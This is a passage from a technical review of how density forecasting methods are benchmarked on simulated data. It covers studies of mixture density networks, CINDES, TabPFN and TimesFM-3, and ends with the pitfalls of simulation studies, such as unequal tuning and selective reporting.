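| B, spread 20% too large | 0.030 | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.0064 | 0.160 |
| C, spread 20% too small | 0.058 | 0.111 | 0.108 | 0.0117 | 0.160 |

A is the best forecast by every measure except the Wasserstein distance, which ranks it last and does not distinguish B from C. For forecasts close to the truth, the KL divergence is about four times the squared Hellinger distance, so a Hellinger distance of 0.1 corresponds to roughly 0.04 nats. This approximation fails for a forecast that assigns zero density to outcomes that can occur, because its KL divergence can be infinite even when its total variation distance is only 0.01.

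### Simulated financial returns

Rothfuss, Ferreira and colleagues (2019) presented an early benchmark of this kind for neural networks in *Conditional Density Estimation with Neural Networks*. They wrote four simulators with exact conditional densities, three of them modelled on financial data. In EconDensity, the outcome is normal with mean x² and standard deviation 1 + x. In ArmaJump, a series drifts back towards its long-run average, but one step in ten has a downward jump and three times the usual noise. In SkewNormal, the skewness changes with x. The last simulator is a mixture of normal distributions.

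They tested mixture density networks and kernel mixture networks. A kernel mixture network places normal bumps at fixed points among the training outcomes, and the neural network chooses only the weight of each bump for a given x. Both overfit badly when trained by plain maximum likelihood, so Rothfuss and colleagues added fresh random noise to every x and y during training. If the noise in y has standard deviation η, it adds approximately

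−(η²/2) × ∂² ln q(y | x) / ∂y²

to the training loss at each point. For a normal forecast with standard deviation s this is η²/(2s²), a penalty that grows quickly as the forecast narrows around a training point. The cost is some blurring. If the true conditional distribution is normal with the same standard deviation as the noise, the network learns twice the true variance, which costs 0.097 nats however many data it has. A narrower true distribution makes the cost larger.

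Rothfuss and colleagues measured the Hellinger distance at ten values of x between the 10% and 90% quantiles and averaged over five random seeds. Noise lowered the distance substantially, especially with few training points, though strong noise made results worse on ArmaJump. They then compared six estimators on three of the simulators, with up to 6,000 training points. On EconDensity, a conditional kernel density estimator did better than the networks at small sample sizes, but the networks had caught up by 6,000 points. On the other two simulators, the networks did better at every size. The paper plots the results as curves and does not tabulate the margins.

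This comparison favours the networks somewhat. Rothfuss and colleagues chose the noise level with a grid search that minimised the distance to the true distribution, then ran the benchmark on the same simulators. A forecaster with real data could not tune this way.

Their only log scores come from real data, 3,169 days of returns on the Euro Stoxx 50 share index, with the last 633 days held out. The scores are average log-likelihoods, so higher is better.

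| Method | Default settings | Settings chosen by cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture density network, no noise | 3.139 | – |
| Mixture density network, with noise | 3.754 | 3.835 |
| Kernel mixture network, with noise | 3.797 | 3.830 |
| Conditional kernel density estimator | 3.337 | 3.814 |

Choosing the kernel estimator's bandwidths by cross-validation instead of a rule of thumb raised its held-out log-likelihood by 0.48 nats per day. After that change, the best network scored only 0.021 nats per day higher. The true distribution of the returns is unknown, so we don't know how much the score could still improve.

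### Ten processes and five methods

*Generative and Nonparametric Approaches for Conditional Distribution Estimation* covers more kinds of process, with 5,000 training pairs and ten runs for each. The oldest method, by Hall and Yao, estimates the distribution of the outcome given a single weighted sum of the inputs. FlexCode and DeepCDE write the density as a weighted sum of cosine curves. FlexCode learns the weights with random forests, and DeepCDE uses a neural network. GCDS trains a network to turn random noise into outcomes, against a second network trained to distinguish generated pairs from real ones. The diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in many small steps.

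The table gives the average Wasserstein distance of the best two methods on each process.

| Process | Best method | Distance | Runner-up | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1: smooth mean, normal noise, 4 inputs | Diffusion | 0.139 | GCDS | 0.167 |
| M2: M1 with 6 irrelevant inputs | Diffusion | 0.214 | FlexCode | 0.221 |
| M3: M1 with correlated inputs | Diffusion | 0.135 | DeepCDE | 0.161 |
| M4: M1 with hidden random signs | Hall and Yao | 0.083 | DeepCDE | 0.100 |
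| M5: M1 with hidden random scales | DeepCDE | 0.103 | Diffusion | 0.123 |
| M6: spread depends on the inputs | Diffusion | 0.301 | GCDS | 0.515 |
| M7: mild mixture noise, 30 inputs | Diffusion | 0.825 | DeepCDE | 1.247 |
| M8: strong mixture noise, 30 inputs | FlexCode | 2.723 | Diffusion | 3.385 |
| M9: mean oscillates rapidly with x | FlexCode | 0.296 | DeepCDE | 0.442 |
| M10: seven outcomes at once | Diffusion | 0.216 | GCDS | 0.617 |

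The Wasserstein distance made this comparison possible because it can be computed for all three methods from 2,000 simulated outcomes at each test input. Log-likelihood could not score them all, because GCDS and the diffusion model return only samples, and a cosine series can give a negative density, which has no logarithm.

The drawback is that the distances are in the units of the outcome and so have no common scale. The larger values for M8 therefore partly reflect larger outcomes. The distances are also fairly insensitive to the tails, because a forecast that gives zero density to a few possible outcomes is penalized only for the distance from those outcomes to the nearest probability.

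Even the true distribution would not score zero, because two independent samples of 2,000 from the same standard normal distribution are about 0.04 apart on average. If the study also used 2,000 draws to represent the truth, the true distribution would score about 0.04 on M1, where the diffusion model scored 0.139. On M4, where the outcomes are more spread out, it would score closer to 0.05, so sampling noise may account for a good part of the best model's 0.083. The results don't include a score for the true distribution.

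The study also reports squared errors of the conditional mean and standard deviation, which can be roughly converted to nats for M1. The true distribution there is normal with variance 1, so the excess NLL is approximately half the squared error of the mean plus the squared error of the standard deviation. This gives 0.020 nats for the diffusion model, 0.028 for GCDS, 0.038 for DeepCDE and 0.047 for FlexCode. The approximation holds only if the learned distributions are also close to normal, and a wiggly cosine series would have a higher excess NLL than this estimate.

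A baseline that ignores the inputs would have changed the interpretation of the results for two processes. In M9, the outcome is exp(sin(20X + ε)), where X and ε are standard normal. A forecast that ignores X has a squared error of 0.236 in the conditional mean. DeepCDE, GCDS and the diffusion model scored 0.238, 0.238 and 0.239, so they learned essentially nothing about how the mean depends on X. FlexCode did better, with an error of 0.113.

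In M4, the hidden signs make the conditional mean zero at every x. A forecast that gave every case the overall distribution of outcomes would have no error in the mean and a squared error of about 0.005 in the standard deviation. No method beat this baseline on either measure. Hall and Yao's method did best, with errors of 0.0028 in the mean and 0.0061 in the standard deviation. It came last on M1 to M3, and probably won here because ignoring most of the input does no harm in M4.

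### Locally explosive series

Dumitrescu, Peignon and Thomas (2026), in *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series*, do compute KL divergences from a true density, for one process. They study series that grow like a bubble and then collapse. In the simplest case

Xₜ = 0.9 Xₜ₊₁ + εₜ,

where the shocks εₜ are independent and heavy-tailed. Today's value depends on tomorrow's, so a very large value today means either that the series will keep growing or that it is about to fall back. The forecast for the next step then has two peaks. With Cauchy shocks and an extreme value today, the chance of continued growth is about 0.9 and the chance of collapse about 0.1.

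The researchers estimate the process from 300 observations, then simulate 2,000 observations from the estimated process and train a mixture density network on them. The network's components are skewed and heavy-tailed instead of normal. They use another 1,000 simulated observations for tuning and recalibration. The competing methods use the same estimates, so every score includes both the error of estimating the process from 300 observations and the error of the density method.

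The true forecast density has a closed formula only for this process with Cauchy shocks. In that case, they calculate the KL divergence over an evenly spaced grid of values of Xₜ, from the 1% to the 99% quantile. For other shocks and three more complicated processes, they score the forecasts on 1,000 simulated outcomes but give no score for the true density.

For this process, the chain rule for joint NLLs gives that missing score. The entropy of the pair (Xₜ, Xₜ₊₁) equals the entropy of Xₜ plus the average entropy of Xₜ₊₁ given Xₜ, and it also equals the entropy of Xₜ₊₁ plus the average entropy of Xₜ given Xₜ₊₁. Because the series is stationary, Xₜ and Xₜ₊₁ have the same entropy, so the two conditional entropies are equal. Given Xₜ₊₁, the only uncertainty about Xₜ is the shock, so the entropy floor for forecasting one step ahead is the entropy of the shock, even where the forecast density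 has no formula. For Cauchy shocks of scale 0.5, this floor is ln(2π), or 1.838 nats.

The last column below gives the published log scores minus this floor, the exact entropy. These differences are accurate only to about 0.1 nats, because subtracting it does not remove the sampling noise from the 1,000 outcomes.

| Method | KL, central values of Xₜ | KL, extreme values | KL, whole grid | Excess NLL on simulated outcomes |
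|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture density network | 0.165 | 0.379 | 0.358 | 0.41 |
| Nadaraya–Watson kernel estimator | 0.559 | 3.961 | 3.632 | 1.91 |
| Gourieroux and Jasiak's estimator | 0.125 | 12.41 | 11.22 | 1.96 |
| Lanne and colleagues' simulation method | 0.209 | 18.86 | 17.05 | 2.59 |
| FlexZBoost, a boosted-tree version of FlexCode | 2.079 | 2.967 | 2.881 | 3.21 |

The network is clearly best on both measures, but FlexZBoost ranks second on the grid and last on simulated outcomes. Most of this difference in rank comes from the grid, which has only about a tenth of its points between the 10% and 90% quantiles, where the process spends 80% of its time and where FlexZBoost is worst. The grid is therefore suited to assessing behaviour during bubbles, while the last column estimates the expected excess NLL over the process as it runs.

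Dumitrescu and colleagues count the network as best in 294 of 300 one-step-ahead comparisons on simulated outcomes. These come from only 20 settings (four processes with five kinds of shock), each scored in 15 related ways. The tables don't report how much the scores vary between estimation samples, and one result suggests that this variation matters. On the most complicated process, the network's NLL is 1.896 with a tail index of 1.4, 2.613 with 1.6 and 1.773 with 1.8. Tails get lighter as the index rises, so the jump at 1.6 looks like one unlucky estimate or fit.

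The network's lead also shrinks as the tails become lighter. On the simplest process, its NLL is 1.50 nats below the runner-up's with Cauchy shocks and 0.35 below with a tail index of 1.8. Part of the lead may come from tuning, since the network had 100 tuning trials while the Nadaraya–Watson estimator kept a rule-of-thumb bandwidth. That kind of rule raised a kernel estimator's NLL by 0.48 nats on the share index.

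A third check compares the mean and higher moments of each forecast with values from known formulas. The network had the smallest error in 40 of 64 cases, both for extreme values of Xₜ and over the whole grid. The other methods look closer to the network on this test, but it is a weaker test because errors in different parts of a density can cancel in its moments.

### CINDES

*CINDES* (Dai, Fan and colleagues, 2025) turns density estimation into classification, as Riu's method does. It draws a fake outcome for each training pair, uniformly over the range of the data, and trains a neural network to tell real pairs from fake ones. At any x and y, the odds that a pair is real equal the true density times the volume of the range, so dividing the network's odds by that volume gives a density estimate.

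The simulations use 500, 2,000 or 8,000 training points, a validation set a quarter of that size, and 100 replications. The competitors are a random-forest version of the same idea, a masked autoregressive flow (a network that reshapes a normal distribution) and LinCDE, which uses boosted trees. The measure is the average absolute difference between the true and estimated densities at uniformly drawn outcomes. The table gives results for the process in which the outcome comes from a mixture of two normal distributions that depend on four inputs.

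| Training points | CINDES | Random forest | Autoregressive flow | LinCDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.378 | 0.386 | 0.363 | 0.350 |
| 2,000 | 0.261 | 0.328 | 0.283 | 0.323 |
| 8,000 | 0.168 | 0.288 | 0.255 | 0.319 |

Dai and colleagues write that CINDES has the smallest error at all sample sizes, but its error on this process is the third smallest at 500 points. On the other processes with a single outcome, it has the smallest error at every size. With 8,000 points, its error is 0.047 against 0.056 for LinCDE on a process with four inputs, and 0.042 against 0.047 on one with 20 inputs. It also has the smallest error with 16 inputs and four outcomes, narrowly ahead of the random forest.

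As the training set grows sixteenfold, the flow's error falls only from 0.176 to 0.158 on the process with four inputs and from 0.171 to 0.157 on the process with 20. A likely reason is that the flow is misspecified. In the usual version of this flow, each layer only shifts and rescales the outcome, so with a single outcome the result is always a normal distribution. The true densities in these two processes stop abruptly at −1 and 1, which a normal distribution cannot match. With four inputs, the density is a straight line between those limits, typically about three times as high at one end as at the other. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance as such a density has an error of about 0.155, close to where the flow stops improving on both processes. Its excess is about 0.18 nats, which no amount of data would remove.

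The error measure does not multiply by the volume of the outcome range, so its values are hard to compare between processes. With four outcomes, each between −1 and 1, the standard total variation distance is eight times the published number. The 0.0105 that CINDES reaches with 8,000 points therefore corresponds to about 0.084, which is larger than the 0.042 on the process with 20 inputs.

Dai and colleagues use the NLL only for real measurements from a laboratory light tunnel. CINDES has the lowest average NLL for nine of 12 single variables and two of four groups of variables. The random forest does best on the angles of the polarising filters, individually and jointly.

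### Tabular foundation models

The largest of these benchmarks, *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (Izbicki and Rodrigues, 2026), tested three versions of TabPFN and TabICL on 39 datasets, all of them real. These models are transformers pretrained on a very large number of synthetic prediction tasks. Given a table of training rows, they return predictive distributions for new rows without further fitting.

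The main score is the conditional density estimation (CDE) loss, the average over test inputs of ∫q² dy minus twice the density that the forecast q gave to the outcome. The forecast's expected loss exceeds that of the true density p by the integrated squared error between them. For the log score, the corresponding excess is the KL divergence. But the true density's expected CDE loss, −∫p² dy, is unknown for real data.

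| Training rows | Datasets | Datasets on which a foundation model was best | Average ranks of the foundation models | Best average rank of any other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39 | 32 | 2.2, 2.3, 7.0 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 39 | 36 | 2.1, 2.3, 2.6 | 8.4 |
| 20,000 | 16 | 12 | 2.7, 2.9, 3.4 | 4.4 |

The foundation models had the best log-likelihood and CRPS on most datasets. When there were many rows, their calibration was sometimes worse than that of neural networks trained on the specific task. In a test on galaxy distances, TabPFN with 50,000 galaxies beat every other method trained on 500,000.

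The paper simulates one process, with two peaks whose positions, widths and weights depend on the inputs. In plots for three test inputs, TabPFN recovers both peaks from 200 training points, while a flow and FlexCode need more points and still show false peaks. The comparison is only visual, with no scores. Scoring against a known truth would be particularly useful here, because TabPFN's forecasts approximate Bayesian prediction under its synthetic training tasks and so should be best on processes that resemble those tasks. Results on the 39 real datasets show that this prior suits many ordinary tables, but not how far the forecasts are from the best possible.

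### Sample size, dimension and shape

Flexible methods need enough data before they outperform more rigid ones. The kernel estimator beat the networks on EconDensity when samples were small, and CINDES overtook two more rigid methods on the mixture process between 500 and 2,000 points. Foundation models reach the same flexibility with fewer rows because they learn a prior from synthetic tasks. Their lead narrows at 20,000 rows, though this may be partly because only 16 datasets are that large. The ten-process comparison fixed the training set at 5,000 pairs, so it cannot show at what sample size the ranking changes.

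The step from M1 to M2 gives the cleanest evidence on dimension because it only adds six irrelevant inputs. The squared error of the conditional mean rose from 0.028 to 0.069 for the diffusion model and from 0.046 to 0.119 for GCDS, but only from 0.042 to 0.048 for FlexCode. Random forests are good at ignoring irrelevant inputs. The diffusion model still had the lowest Wasserstein distance on M2, by 0.007. In the CINDES simulations, the number of inputs changes together with the shape of the true distribution, so the two effects cannot be separated.

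The shape of the true distribution matters at least as much. FlexCode was the best of four methods on M8, which has strong mixture noise, and by far the best on M9. But it was the worst of five on M6, which has normal noise whose spread depends on the inputs. Its squared error in the standard deviation there was 34.4, against 0.08 for the diffusion model. The boosted-tree version of FlexCode also had the worst log score on Cauchy shocks. A benchmark with only one or two of these shapes could have made FlexCode look either excellent or very poor.

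### Why the margins cannot be pooled

| Comparison | Training sizes | Repetitions | Score against the truth | Where it uses the log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rothfuss and colleagues | up to 6,000 | 5 seeds | Hellinger | Share index |
| The ten-process comparison | 5,000 | 10 runs | Wasserstein, errors of mean and spread | Nowhere |
| Dumitrescu and colleagues | 300 to estimate, 2,000 simulated | One value per setting | KL and squared error, one process only | Simulated outcomes and gas prices |
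| Dai and colleagues | 500 to 12,000 | 100 | Total variation | Light tunnel |
| Izbicki and Rodrigues | 50 to 20,000 | 5 splits, or 50 at the smallest size | None | Real tables |

Mixture density networks appear in three of these comparisons. They lead on simulated returns and explosive series, but on real tables with 20,000 rows their average rank is 5.8, behind the foundation models and a flow. The networks differ in their components, tuning and the amount of noise added in training, so the results do not conflict, but they do not establish a general ranking.

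Reporting the true distribution's log score would have put many of these simulations on a common scale with little extra work. On EconDensity, for example, the true distribution has an expected NLL of 1.954 nats, which can be computed with one numerical integral. The mixture density network, the kernel mixture network and the kernel estimators all return densities, so estimating how far their expected NLL exceeds that figure requires only a fresh test set. For methods that return samples, the samples would first have to be converted to densities.

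## What success in a simulation shows about real forecasts

Suppose a careful simulation study finds that method M has the smallest excess NLL of the methods compared. A forecaster who adopts M for real data because of this result is also relying on five other claims.

1. The simulated processes resemble the one that produces the real outcomes.
2. The average over processes gives each one a weight that suits the forecaster's work.
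3. The simulated inputs have the same distribution as the inputs the forecaster will meet.
4. The real process does not change between fitting and use.
5. The researcher gave every method an equal chance to do well.

### How close the processes must be

Small differences between a simulator and reality can reverse a close ranking. In the running example, forecast A beats forecast B by 0.010 nats when the noise in y has a standard deviation of 1. If the real noise has a standard deviation of 1.1, B beats A by 0.023 nats. The order changes once the real standard deviation is about 3% larger than the simulated one, and detecting a 3% difference would take about 2,000 real observations. Larger leads are safer. A beats the forecast that ignores x by 0.327 nats, and it stays ahead until the real noise is about 50% larger than the simulated noise.

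Researchers often don't check how closely their simulated processes match real ones. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2017) reviewed 100 articles from one volume of a medical statistics journal. Of the 97 simulation studies that drew data from a parametric model, 69 used no real data to choose the parameter values.

A simulation that matches one real process may still not represent the applications it is meant to cover. In *Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data*, Sauer, Lange and colleagues (2025) call a process realistic if it reflects some real process, but they call a set of processes practically relevant only if its parameter values are distributed as they are in the intended applications. Few studies specify those applications, so readers may assume that the results apply more widely than they do.

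### Methods that share the simulator's assumptions

A method does well when the researcher builds its assumptions into the simulator, so the choice of noise can determine which method wins. Suppose the truth is a straight line with normal noise and each method gets 100 training points. A linear regression with normal errors has three parameters to estimate, so its expected excess is about 0.015 nats. A flexible network that also has to learn the shape of the noise might have an excess of 0.05 and lose. If the noise instead follows a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the regression's excess cannot fall below 0.195 nats with any amount of data, and a network with an excess of 0.05 wins easily.

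Models pretrained on synthetic data can have the same advantage without anyone intending it, because pretraining gives them something like a prior. In the unknown-mean example, a forecaster with the simulator's prior, N(0, 1), has an expected excess of 0.203 nats after one observation, compared with 0.347 for the flat-prior forecast. If the real means have a standard deviation of 3, that forecaster's expected excess rises to 0.869, while the flat-prior forecast's stays at 0.347. More data reduce both the benefit of a good prior and the harm of a bad one, so the prior matters most when training samples are short.

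### The TimesFM-3 study

Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, used simulated data to evaluate TimesFM-3, a time-series model with 330 million parameters that Google released in August 2026. Given the history of a series, the model forecasts future values without further training. Public benchmarks are a poor test of such models because the models may have trained on them. In a 2025 survey that the paper cites, only about 6% of the 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 models had never appeared in any model's training data.

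TimesFM-3 cannot have memorised series generated after its training, but it may still be familiar with the type of process that produced them. Google trained it partly on synthetic series, and Ebrahim and colleagues note that such collections contain autoregressive and seasonal patterns, level shifts and sparse spikes, much like their own simulations.

The simulation used nine processes. Four are linear processes that ARIMA, a standard family of time-series models, can represent exactly, and one matches exponential smoothing, another standard family. Neither family can represent the next three, which are a series with a sudden jump in level, growth that levels off, and demand that is usually zero. The ninth is a linear process with changing volatility. Each process was combined with histories of 24, 48, 96 and 200 steps, which gave 36 scenarios. Each scenario had 200 series, for a total of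 7,200. Every method forecast the next 12 steps of each series.

TimesFM-3 returns only nine quantiles, so the comparison does not use the NLL. The main measure is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), the average absolute error divided by the average error of a simple rule that repeats past values, measured on the series' own history. The second is the quantile loss, averaged over the nine quantiles. The table divides each method's MASE by the best MASE in the same scenario, so the best method scores 1.

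| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst ratio without the two shortest seasonal scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Average of three classical methods | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |

Seasonal naive repeats the value from one season earlier, and Theta extrapolates after removing a fixed seasonal pattern. TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in 16 scenarios and automatic ARIMA in 10. TimesFM-3 was close to the best method in every scenario, while every classical method did badly in at least one.

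Classical methods benefited from matching the simulator's process only when they had enough data. Exponential smoothing had 2.7 times the error of seasonal naive on 24 observations from an exponential-smoothing process, because the software never selected a seasonal model when it had only two seasonal cycles of data. With at least four cycles, automatic ARIMA's error on seasonal ARIMA data was 21–24% lower than TimesFM-3's.

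The gap in worst ratios depends on which methods are in the comparison, because each ratio is relative to the best method. In a variant with randomly drawn parameters, the classical methods were not told the seasonal period and had to detect seasonality themselves. Automatic ARIMA's worst ratio was then 1.58 and TimesFM-3's was 1.55. ARIMA had not improved in its worst scenario. Its ratio fell because seasonal naive, without the true period, was no longer the best method there.

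Ebrahim and colleagues also tried to measure familiarity. Among series of similar length and difficulty, TimesFM-3's advantage over automatic ARIMA was about 4–6% larger on the three processes that neither classical family can represent. The comparison cannot show how much of this is due to familiarity and how much to ARIMA being the wrong model for those processes.

Ebrahim and colleagues then turned to real data, starting with 1,000 monthly series from M4, a 2018 forecasting competition. They described each series by four features, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality. The nine processes with fixed parameters closely matched 48.5% of the M4 series on these features, and processes with randomly drawn parameters matched 75.8%. They then used the ten simulated series most similar to each M4 series to predict how TimesFM-3 would compare with automatic ARIMA on it. These predictions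 had a correlation of only 0.06 with the actual results, and guessing the same number for every series would have done as well. Similar summary features are therefore weak evidence that a simulated ranking will hold for a particular real series.

TimesFM-3 and automatic ARIMA were nearly tied on M4, with average errors of 0.914 and 0.923. In the competition's official test period, TimesFM-3 was level with the entries that had ranked fifth to seventh. TimesFM-3's documented training data end before January 2025. On 101 US macroeconomic series from January 2025 to June 2026, its average error was 0.607 and automatic ARIMA's was 0.540, but the difference was not statistically significant.

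### The weights on processes and inputs

An average score over simulated processes is useful to a forecaster only if the weights suit the series they forecast. With equal weights, intermittent demand makes up 11% of the TimesFM-3 simulation. Only 1.5% of the M4 series were closest to that process, while a spare-parts warehouse might have almost no other kind of series. On intermittent demand, TimesFM-3 had a slightly higher quantile loss than a forecast that used the quantiles of each series' own history.

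Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025), in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, discuss the same problem when researchers combine several simulation studies. If one study has 100 settings and two others have four and ten, averaging over settings gives the largest study 88% of the weight, while averaging over studies gives it a third. Adding near-duplicates can change either average. Bartoš and colleagues conclude that such a benchmark is mainly useful for ruling out clearly poor methods, not for naming a best one. They also distinguish what a user can observe, such as the sample size, from what stays unknown, such as why some values are missing. A forecaster can look up the scenarios that match the observable features and check whether a method still performs well as the unknown features vary.

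The input distribution matters in a similar way. Suppose a forecast is perfect when x is between −2 and 2 and has an excess of 0.2 nats elsewhere. The average excess is 0.009 nats if the simulator draws x from N(0, 1), but 0.032 nats if real inputs follow N(1, 1). Researchers can avoid this mismatch by resampling the inputs from a real dataset and simulating only the outcomes, which Sauer and colleagues call Plasmode simulation. The true distribution of each outcome given its inputs is still known, as in Wizgall and colleagues' benchmark.

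### When the process changes

A real process may change after the forecaster has fitted a model. Lin, Zuo and colleagues (2026) simulated such changes to test 24 forecasting methods in *Beyond Average Error Through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting*. The methods were 15 neural networks trained on the simulated series, five pretrained models and four statistical methods. Each test compared two versions of a process that differed in one feature, such as how often it switched between two states.

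They used squared error, which splits into two parts:

expected squared error = variance of the outcome + (forecast − true conditional mean)².

The variance measures how unpredictable the future is, and the other term, called oracle distance, measures how far the forecast is from the best one. The reference mean can use hidden states that no forecaster sees, so oracle distance partly reflects information the forecaster lacks. If only the variance has risen, a better model will not help, and the user should prepare for larger errors.

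When the simulated process switched states more often, 14 of the 24 methods had a higher squared error but were closer to the true conditional mean. This may be because the best forecast under fast switching is close to the long-run average, which is easy to learn. In another test, Lin and colleagues strengthened the links between four series while keeping the fitted models unchanged. Oracle distance accounted for only 0.7–3.9% of the increase in expected squared error. They point out that stronger links spread noise further in these linear systems, so the result may not hold for nonlinear ones.

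The log score can attribute part of an increase in loss to the forecast when squared error attributes all of it to noise. Suppose the noise in the running example doubles to a standard deviation of 2 while forecast A stays the same. A's expected squared error rises from 1.04 to 4.04, entirely because the noise variance is larger. Its expected NLL rises by 1.5 nats, of which 0.69 comes from a higher entropy floor and 0.81 from a larger KL divergence, because A's spread is now much too narrow. A user who needs intervals or tail probabilities would therefore have good reason to replace A.

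Lin and colleagues also checked whether their findings recurred. They chose five patterns from the first ten random seeds, wrote a test for each, and ran three new batches of ten seeds. In the only pattern that held up in every batch, four methods came closer to the true mean at long horizons when switching was frequent. A trend-related pattern that had looked convincing in the first plots disappeared, and another reversed in all three batches. The new batches came from the same simulators, so the patterns that failed did so even before being tested on real data.

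### Tuning and selective reporting

Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, showed how easily a simulation can favour a method. They invented a prediction method by adding weights from a random forest to the elastic net, an established form of penalised regression, and expected no gain. In a preregistered simulation, it performed almost identically to the ordinary elastic net. They then changed the data-generating process so that few inputs mattered and one had a nonlinear effect, dropped the elastic net from the comparison, and reported only the settings with little data per input. After these changes, the invented method looked better than its established competitors. Each change had a respectable justification, and a reader of the final version could not have detected most of them.

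Even researchers with no favourite method must choose between many defensible ways of comparing methods. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting survival on 18 cancer datasets. They combined nine selections of datasets, two performance measures, four ways of handling failed runs and four ways of averaging, which gave 288 analyses. Eight methods came first in at least one analysis, and four others came second at best. The remaining method, which ignores all information about the patient, came third at best. The choice of datasets and performance measure affected the rankings most. Some of this variation is probably noise, since most of the selections contained only eight to ten datasets.

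Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, looked for the effect in published work. They took two pairs of papers, where both papers in a pair proposed a new method for the same task, and tested each method on the other paper's design. Three of the four methods did worse on the other paper's design, mainly because the data were different. Four methods are too few to estimate how common this is, and bias is not the only explanation, since authors know their own method best and may have designed it for the kind of data they used.

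Tuning one method more than the others favours it, just as choosing a favourable process does. Unequal tuning may have helped the neural networks in the density comparisons of Rothfuss and colleagues and of Dumitrescu and colleagues. Results can also depend on the software. On one seasonal scenario in the TimesFM-3 study, automatic exponential smoothing had an error of 2.41 in one package and 1.04 in another, because the first package's optimiser settled on a poor value. If Ebrahim and colleagues had run only the first package, they would have blamed the method for the larger error.

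### Planning and reporting

Morris and colleagues propose planning and reporting every simulation study under five headings, abbreviated ADEMP. The table applies these headings to a study of excess NLL.

| Heading | What the researcher should state |
|---|---|
| Aims | Whether the study is meant to show that a method can work, to find where it breaks, or to guide a choice between methods |
| Data-generating mechanisms | The code, the parameter values and the reasons for them |
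| Estimands (the quantities to estimate) | The reference distribution and whether parameters stay fixed |
| Methods | Software versions and the tuning effort for each method |
| Performance measures | Excess NLL with its standard error, and any others chosen in advance |

The simulated processes should include some on which the new method is expected to lose. Pawel and colleagues want journal reviewers to ask for these, and to be dissatisfied with papers in which one method wins everywhere. For a mixture density network, one such case is a straight line with normal noise and few training points.

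Registering a protocol in advance limits later changes, but less than it does in medicine. A clinical trial is too expensive to run twice, whereas a researcher can run a simulation in private until it gives the desired result and then register it, as Pawel and colleagues acknowledge. Ebrahim and colleagues last edited their protocol 22 minutes before the first forecast, according to their own computer's clock, and the first public copy appeared after the forecasts. The protocol was still useful. It contained five predictions, none of which held without qualification, and Ebrahim and colleagues published them along with 15 departures from the plan.

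A stronger safeguard is to have different people write the processes and propose the methods. Bartoš and colleagues suggest shared benchmarks to which anyone can add a process, a method or a performance measure. Developers would then test a new method on processes that other people had written. They could still tune their methods to the benchmark's average score, so the benchmark needs a steady supply of new processes.

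### Simulators fitted to real data

Another remedy is to estimate the simulator's parameters from real datasets. Sauer and colleagues recommend selecting many datasets by a stated rule and building one simulator from each. In two reviews they cite, most studies of this kind used only one or two datasets and rarely explained the choice. They also warn of circularity. If a researcher fits a mixture density network to real data and simulates from it, other mixture density networks will have an advantage in the comparison.

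A fitted simulator can still mislead. Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński (2018), in *Mostly Harmless Simulations?*, tested two ways of building a simulator to choose among estimators of a treatment effect. They used data on a job-training programme that had assigned places at random, so they could check the estimators' true performance. Both approaches were worse than picking an estimator at random when the aim was to minimise bias, because the simulator has to reproduce each estimator's bias, which often comes from features of the data that the simulator's model leaves out. The approaches did better on mean squared error, but a simple bootstrap, which resamples the original data, was at least as good. The researchers tested effect estimators rather than forecasts, but a density forecast can also be misspecified because of a feature that the simulator lacks.

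Forecasters can catch the problem more easily than Advani and colleagues could, because real outcomes eventually arrive. They can score two methods on the same held-out outcomes, and the unknown entropy cancels in the difference between the scores. For a pretrained model, those outcomes should be more recent than its training data.

Researchers can score the simulator itself on real data. A fitted simulator implies a predictive distribution, and if the simulator were exactly right, no forecast could have a lower expected negative log-likelihood. Suppose method M scores 0.1 nats better than the simulator's own distribution on a large real test set. The simulator is then at least about 0.1 nats from the real process in KL divergence, so a 0.01-nat lead for one method over another in simulation is weak evidence that it would also lead on real data. If M doesn't beat the simulator, the simulator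 may still be wrong, because both may miss the same feature of the real data.

### Simulation as a way to find failures

A simulated failure is easier to interpret than a simulated success. The claim that M will forecast better in practice needs all five assumptions, but one plausible process on which M does badly is enough to disprove the claim that M is reliable. Because the true distribution is known, an unpredictable future can't explain the failure. In a longer test, Ebrahim and colleagues simulated growth that had already levelled off near 200 and asked models to forecast the next 48 steps. TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by the last step, and two other pretrained models also forecast a decline. The same error could appear with real data, but it would be hard to distinguish from a forecast of a downturn that happened not to come.

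Morris and colleagues defend simulating even unrealistic data-generating processes, because pushing a method until it breaks shows when and how it fails. The researcher can also change one feature at a time, which is rarely possible with real data. In one check, Lin and colleagues removed the most recent observation from a model's input without changing the process. The whole increase in expected error then appeared in the oracle distance, as it should have.

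Changing one feature at a time can also reveal the cause of a failure when the method is simple enough to inspect. Theta's error on a seasonal process rose from 1.94 with 48 observations to 4.16 with 200, although more data would normally reduce it. The seasonal pattern in that process drifts, and Theta estimates one fixed pattern from the entire history, so old observations make its forecasts worse. Nobody can yet explain TimesFM-3's false decline in a similar way, because its parameters have no individual meaning.

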